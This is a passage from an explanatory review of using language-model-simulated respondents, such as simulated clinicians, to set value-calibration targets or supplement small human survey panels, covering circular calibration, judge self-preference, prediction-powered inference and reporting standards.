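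*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers another explanation for some apparent self-preference: models judge poorly on questions they find hard. A model that gets a question wrong may prefer its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when judging. The researchers therefore propose comparing this preference with the model's preference for an equally wrong answer from a similar model. The distinction matters for understanding judges, but in circular calibration, both real self-preference and poor judgment on hard questions let the tested model's mistakes into the target.

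A bias shared by all eight judges, such as overvaluing length, would cancel out of $D$ and not show up as self-preference, just as a shared error cancels out of the calibration gap. In Ansari and colleagues' main test, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better, though the longer answers may also have been of higher quality. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study could not show which rankings were closest to theirs.

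In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found no clear sign of family bias in a smaller test. They used five model judges to evaluate two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. But they stress that judges can agree with each other and still be inaccurate, for example because they share a bias.

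A model that only converts written answers into numbers can cause a related problem. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write survey answers and then rate them on a five-point scale. The errors in its ratings had a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87 for a method that compares each answer's wording with sample statements. The variance was almost as low when GPT-4o, another company's model, rated Claude's answers. Low variance is not necessarily a fault. In a separate test, both models' ratings matched the reference ratings more often (87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o) than the comparison method's did (65% to 67%).

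### Has anyone done this with simulated clinicians?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used simulated clinicians to set the values that a language model was then tested against or adjusted towards. Circular calibration of clinical values is therefore a foreseeable risk rather than an established practice. Mugu and colleagues adjusted models to the answers that a panel of real physicians gave about patient autonomy. A target based on the models' own majority would have hidden most of the problem, because the models largely agreed with one another.

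The closest published example uses simulated professionals to train a statistical model of a disease. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (Schächter, Pechmann and colleagues, 2026) studies children with spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles. The disease model compresses a child's results on a movement test into a few numbers and reconstructs the results from them. A small reconstruction error can matter a great deal if it makes a child seem to have a different type of the disease.

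To prevent this, the researchers had language models classify children's test results as a clinician might. They trained a small network to imitate the classifications, then penalised the disease model whenever the network classified the original and reconstructed results differently. These disagreements fell from about 11% to 7%. The drop is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because the researchers used the same network to penalise the model and to measure the disagreements.

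Schächter and colleagues also had independent evidence from the registry, which recorded when children learned to sit, stand and walk. The adjusted disease model generally predicted these milestones better than the unadjusted one. They still warn that any systematic errors by the simulated clinicians "become part of the training objective". Someone setting a target for ethical weights would have no such milestones to check it against.

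In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, simulated clinicians set the standard for human students. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot each answered a 32-item script concordance test twice, once with course materials and once without. This kind of test gives partial credit for answers chosen by a minority of the experts. The six sets of answers became the scoring key, in place of answers from the 15 to 20 human experts usually recommended. Students who reasoned like real clinicians but unlike these three models would have lost marks.

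DeShong and colleagues' study of a dental hygiene coach comes closest to relying on language models alone. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all 4,000 training and test scenarios, including the coaching feedback, and other models judged the results. No dental hygiene expert had checked the data or graded the answers. The researchers present the study as a trial of their evaluation procedure and say that the scores don't measure clinical quality. They propose expert grading as the final stage.

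### Simulations that avoid the circle

Simulation is safe when the researcher knows the right answer in advance, as with the 500 invented decision-makers in the ValuePrism study. These were mathematical formulas, not language models, and their value weights were correct by definition. The profiles estimated from their choices differed from the true ones by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0126.

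The divergence between Gemini 3 Pro and the pooled physicians was 0.016, not much more than the method's average error in this test, so the difference may mean very little. The test also cannot show that real physicians weigh values as the formula assumes.

A simulated panel can also help researchers prepare a survey, while real respondents still supply the results. The panel may expose a confusing question or a program that misreads answers. Boone and colleagues used simulated experts alongside human ones in this way, and say their trust questionnaires still need validation with patients' families.

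Khan and Prithula's suggestion of sensitivity analysis is reasonable too. A regulator comparing two educational chatbots could score them with the PSI-Delphi weights and then with several very different sets. The choice of weights hardly matters if the same chatbot scores highest every time, but if the winner changes, the decision depends on values and a human panel is worth paying for.

### Real panels are biased too

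Defenders of simulated panels can fairly reply that real panels also have errors. The ValuePrism physicians, for example, were a convenience sample. If $h$ now stands for the answer of the profession as a whole, a real panel's answer is $h+u$, where $u$ is the panel's error, and the measured gap is $m-u$.

A poor human panel tends to make a model look worse than it is, while a simulated panel that shares the model's errors makes it look better. If the human panel's error is unrelated to the model's, the expected squared gap between their answers is the sum of the two variances, so a poor panel widens the gap on average and prompts further investigation. Shared errors narrow the gap and remove the reason to investigate. Human panels may also share some of the model's errors, because language models learn from texts that physicians write and may pick up some of their biases.

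The errors may also differ greatly in size. With a standard deviation of 19 points, the average autonomy weight of five randomly chosen physicians would typically be within about 8.5 points of the average for all such physicians. The simulated panel in the earlier example was off by 30.9 points, and adding more simulated respondents would not have reduced that. Busy specialists are hard to sample randomly, and 8.5 points is too imprecise for a final target, but a sample of five would still be enough to show that 12.8% was badly wrong.

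A researcher who wants to rely on simulated answers alone has to show that human answers would give the same result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that anyone who could be confident of that would no longer need the simulation. A researcher who also had even a modest number of human answers to the same questions could estimate the simulated panel's error and correct for it.

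## Correcting simulated answers with a small human panel

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the best-known method for making this correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions from any machine-learning system. In a survey, the predictions are simulated answers. A researcher averages the simulated answers of many personas that represent the whole profession. The researcher also has the model answer as each of the few physicians who took the survey, calculates the average difference between the simulated and real answers, and subtracts that difference from the first average.

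In an invented example, 25 physicians rate how hard they would press a patient to accept treatment, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average is 4.4. The model's simulated answers for the same 25 physicians average 5.2, which is 0.8 too high. Its answers for 10,000 personas representing all physicians average 5.0, and subtracting the 0.8 error gives an estimate of 4.2.

The same calculation can start from the human answers. The model's average answer is 5.2 for these 25 physicians and 5.0 for the whole profession, so the panel probably includes slightly too many insistent physicians by chance. PPI therefore subtracts the 0.2-point difference from the human average, lowering it from 4.4 to 4.2. The simulation contributes only this small adjustment. If the model gave all physicians the same answer, its two averages would be equal and the adjustment would be zero.

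### How many physicians the correction is worth

The general estimator includes a weight $\lambda$, which sets how much of the adjustment to apply:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat Y_j\right).$$

Here $Y_j$ is the real answer of physician $j$, $\hat Y_j$ the simulated answer for the same physician, and $\hat Y_i$ the simulated answer of one of $N$ other personas. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the 4.2 above. The variance is

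$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-\lambda\hat Y)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}{N}.$$

More simulated answers shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. With unlimited simulated answers, the best weight is $\lambda = r\sigma_Y/\sigma_{\hat Y}$, where $r$ is the correlation between real and simulated answers to the same question across respondents, and the $\sigma$s are their standard deviations. Substituting this weight leaves a variance of $(1-r^2)\sigma_Y^2/n$, which is the variance of a purely human panel of size

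$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}.$$

| Correlation $r$ | Effective size of a panel of 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 |
| 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 132 |

Correlations near the top of the table are more realistic. Even the detailed digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study had an average correlation of only 0.20. In the kidney biopsy survey, the nephrologists' characteristics explained 5.3% of the variation in their scores, so a simulation that used those characteristics perfectly would make 25 nephrologists worth only about 26. People's inconsistency also limits the gain. A simulation that captured all of the stable variation that Ahn and colleagues measured (61.2%) would make 25 respondents worth about 64.

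The weight given to the simulated answers also matters. If real and simulated answers have the same spread and a correlation of 0.2, applying the full adjustment raises the variance of the estimate by 60%, so the 25 physicians provide only as much precision as about 16 would without the adjustment. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) solve this problem by estimating the best weight from the data. They describe the result as "essentially never worse" than using the human answers alone.

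That description is less accurate for small samples, because 25 physicians give only a rough estimate of the best weight. A standard result for such estimators is that, when answers are normally distributed, this uncertainty multiplies the variance by about $(n-2)/(n-3)$. With 25 physicians and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size falls from 33 to 32. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls from 26 to just under 25, so the simulation no longer helps.

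### Gains in real surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on a survey of what Americans eat and on two opinion questions. The study used four small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and 100 human answers per question. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. Correction with an estimated weight reduced the error to about 3% to 5%.

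Most of that improvement came from the human answers, since 100 randomly chosen people give an unbiased estimate without any simulation. The simulation added precision equivalent to surveying one to 14 more people. The gain was largest in the diet survey, with personas that described each person's eating habits on an earlier occasion. In every case, applying the full adjustment instead of estimating its weight made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone.

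Krsteski and colleagues also compared ways of using a fixed number of human answers. They got much better estimates when they reserved most of the answers for the correction than when they fine-tuned the model on all of them.

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, extended PPI to experiments. Their design treats human participants as the gold standard and simulated ones as "potentially informative observations". They also provide a method for calculating how many of each to use on a given budget. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that they combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones to estimate which factors influenced the decisions. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Under the formula for an average, both this gain and the best one in the diet survey correspond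 to a correlation of about 0.35 between human and simulated answers.

The moral dilemmas closely resemble professional vignettes. PPI can correct regression coefficients and treatment effects as well as averages, so a researcher could use it for an AMCE or a value profile. The software package *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers seven estimators for randomised experiments and helps researchers divide a budget between human and simulated answers.

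### Why matching the rankings does not help

Correlations between simulated and human results are often far higher than 0.35. In the preventive care survey, the mean correlation between the rankings was 0.83. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.774 between average simulated and average human answers across 133 questions, but the same predictions explained only 4.44% of the differences between people who answered the same question.

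In the formula for effective panel size, the only property of the model that matters is how well its answers correlate with the real answers across people. Suppose a model gives every physician a 4 and the true average is also 4. The researcher doesn't know the model is right, so they estimate its error by subtracting 4 from each of the 25 real answers and averaging the results. Those differences vary as much as the answers themselves, so the corrected average is no more precise than the average of the 25 real answers.

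A researcher can benefit from a model's accuracy across questions only by assuming that its error on a new question will be similar to its errors on earlier ones. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* makes this assumption and gets much larger gains than PPI, which does not need it.

### What a simulated respondent is worth

The study measures a model's worth in human respondents, as Li, Yu and Li did for their 32 model judges. The worth is $\nu = V/G$, where $V$ is the average variance of one person's answer and $G$ the model's average squared error over many questions. A researcher can then treat the model's prediction $c$ as $\nu$ extra people and combine it with the average $\bar x$ of $n$ real ones:

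$$\hat\theta = \frac{n\bar x+\nu c}{n+\nu}.$$

The expected squared error of this estimate is $V/(n+\nu)$, so the combination is worth $n+\nu$ respondents.

The researchers tested 16 models from six developers, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. They used 961 questions from seven large survey programmes, such as the European Social Survey and Afrobarometer. Because the models might have seen those results, the researchers added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all the models had finished training. Most models received a description of the population and estimated the percentage choosing each option. For three small open models, the researchers instead used the probabilities the models assigned to the options.

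| Source of the estimate | Worth on older surveys | Worth on new polls |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all options | 4 | 5 |
| Five open models | 6–8 | 7–11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |
| All 16 models combined | 25 | 50 |
| All 16, if their errors were unrelated | 207 | 331 |

The new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better. Memory probably helped on some older questions, since Claude Fable 5.2's answers were as useful as those of 345 respondents on the famous American General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes.

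The researchers also had three models answer as 16 individual personas and averaged the answers. This had no consistent advantage over asking for the percentages directly. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22 respondents instead of 23, and GPT-6.1 Sol 16 instead of 20, while a small Qwen model improved slightly.

### Why more models add so little

Averaging two equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the worth of either one by $2/(1+\rho)$. This doubles the worth if the errors are uncorrelated, but adds only 11% if the correlation is 0.8. In practice, adding a second model to a stronger one raised the stronger model's worth by a median of 2.7%, about as much as running the same model twice. When the best model misestimated a share by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

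Real answers to other questions in the same survey helped much more than adding other models. On 246 questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 31.2 respondents. Adding 12 other models raised this to 32.7. Putting the real results of three other questions in its prompt raised it to 38.5, and the results of half the survey raised it to 50.5. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped, so the benefit did not come simply from more recent news.

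When a model makes similar errors on related questions, surveying people on one question can help correct its answers to the others. Suppose a model estimates support for one policy at 50% and for a similar policy at 45%, and a survey finds that support for the first is really 60%. If the model makes the same error on both, the best estimate for the second is 55%. If the two errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of 0.8, this adjustment reduces the mean squared error of the second estimate by a factor of 2.5.

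The gains were largest for subgroups, such as younger voters or members of one party. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth as much as answers from 27 members of the subgroup, or 163 when its prompt included the real result for the whole population. The whole-population result alone was worth 15. The study did not test occupations, so it doesn't show whether a model could estimate surgeons' answers from a survey of physicians in general. The overall results in this test also came from polls of at least 1,381 voters, and an overall result from 25 physicians would be much less reliable.

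### The risk of treating a model as extra physicians

Adding 23 simulated respondents to 25 physicians looks far better than adding the one or two that PPI might, but the model's value is an average over many questions. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error on the older surveys, and nobody can tell in advance which questions those will be.

Contested professional questions may well be among them. Suppose 60% of physicians would treat a patient, while the model, exaggerating the consensus as models did in the preventive care survey, estimates 90%. If the 25 physicians also split 60 to 40, the combined estimate is

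$$\frac{25(60\%)+23(90\%)}{48} \approx 74\%.$$

The error of 14 percentage points is larger than the typical sampling error of 25 physicians, which is about 10 points.

Giving the model any weight up to twice the correct one still improves on the human answers alone. But if the model were worth only four physicians on such questions, about what equal shares were worth on the older surveys, giving it the weight of 23 physicians would make the combination worth about 15, and the researcher would have done better to ignore the model. No one has yet measured $\nu$ for a professional panel, and doing so would require real answers from professionals to many similar questions.

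Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use earlier questions more cautiously. A confidence interval from thousands of simulated answers is very narrow, but it may be centred on the wrong value. In their illustration, the true share is 40% and the simulated share is 60%. The interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and it excludes the true share with about 18 or more.

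Using questions that people have already answered, their method finds the largest number of simulated answers for which the intervals still include the human result about as often as they should. It then uses that number for similar new questions. They also use it to estimate how many people the model represents. GPT-4o represented about 58 people on 385 opinion questions. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to reproduce how often students answer correctly, each of the eight models represented about 20 people or fewer. Since these figures come from a different method and different questions, they do not show that GPT-4o is a better simulator than Claude Fable 5.2.

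### How human answers break the circle

PPI removes the main danger of circular calibration, in which simulated professionals set the target for a similar model. If the simulated panel gives patient autonomy too little weight, the matched physicians' answers reveal the error and the correction removes it, apart from sampling error. This works even if the tested model also produced the simulated answers, because the human answers determine the target and the simulation affects only the precision of the estimate.

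Treating the model as extra respondents only partly removes the circularity. With 25 physicians and a model weighted as 23 more respondents, the combined estimate keeps 48% of the model's error. In the earlier example, the simulated panel's weight for autonomy was 30.9 percentage points too low, so the combined target would still be about 15 points too low, and a model with the same bias would look better than it is. PPI is therefore safer than pooling for a calibration target, even though its gain is smaller.

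PPI also requires that the physicians' answers were not used to train the model. They should not be used to choose the prompt either, for the same reason that Mugu and colleagues' prompts needed testing on new cases.

### Where the correction fails

PPI assumes that the human panel is a random sample of the target population, or that the researcher can weight it to resemble one. Suppose 60% of all physicians would respect a patient's refusal of treatment, but 75% of those who volunteer for an ethics survey would. PPI then corrects the simulated estimate towards 75%, and adding simulated answers only makes that wrong estimate look more precise. Weighting can compensate for too many older or academic physicians, but not for the volunteers' greater interest in ethics, which no profile records.

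The personas also have to represent the profession. If they contain unrealistic combinations of age, sex and specialty, PPI would adjust for the resulting difference between the two panels as if it were a chance imbalance in the human one. With a weight of 0.5, an error of 0.4 points in the large panel's average would shift the final estimate by 0.2 points.

If no physician has answered a question, there are no human answers to correct the simulated ones with. Answers to related questions can help, but they are a weak substitute. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, interviewing 100 people on half of a survey added only 19 respondents' worth of information about the other half. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and adding Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 81 respondents, compared with 72 for asking 100 people half the questions and having the model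 estimate the rest.

Estimates for small subgroups also remain imprecise. If five of the 25 physicians are surgeons and the correlation between simulated and real answers is 0.5, the corrected estimate for surgeons is still less precise than one from surveying seven surgeons without simulation. For a yes-or-no question on which surgeons are evenly split, the margin of error would be about 38 percentage points.

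*This human study did not involve human subjects* asks whether, even when all the assumptions hold, a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's error would do just as well with those answers alone. With 25 physicians and a correlation of 0.2, the researcher probably would. The simulation is more attractive when each interview is expensive and the researcher already has the physicians' answers to similar cases, which could raise the correlation.

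### What a study should report

Many studies leave out the information needed to judge a simulated panel. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers. In 35 of them, the researchers checked only averages, and in 11 they also checked the distribution of answers. Only six papers compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none reported how well the average human answer would have predicted those participants' answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which tested a model on new scenarios.

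The problems in these studies suggest a short list of what to report.

| Information | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Results without personas | Whether the personas add anything |
| Results from several models, with versions and dates | Whether the finding depends on the model |
| Human and simulated spread for each question | How much disagreement the simulation loses |
| Correlation across respondents, question by question | How much PPI could gain |
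| Accuracy on human answers that played no part in choosing the model or prompt | Whether the match carries over to new answers |
| The human-only estimate beside the corrected one | What the simulation contributed |
| How the researchers recruited the human panel, and how many people declined | Whom the corrected estimate represents |

For professional panels, the results should also separate settled questions from divided ones, as the preventive care study did.

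No survey association or health research body appears to have a widely adopted reporting standard for simulated panels. *This human study did not involve human subjects* says there is limited guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions. It says uncorrected simulations can help researchers explore ideas and choose which studies to run. For confirmatory research, such as testing whether physicians give autonomy more weight than a model does, it recommends collecting human answers and using a statistical correction whose assumptions the researchers state and defend.
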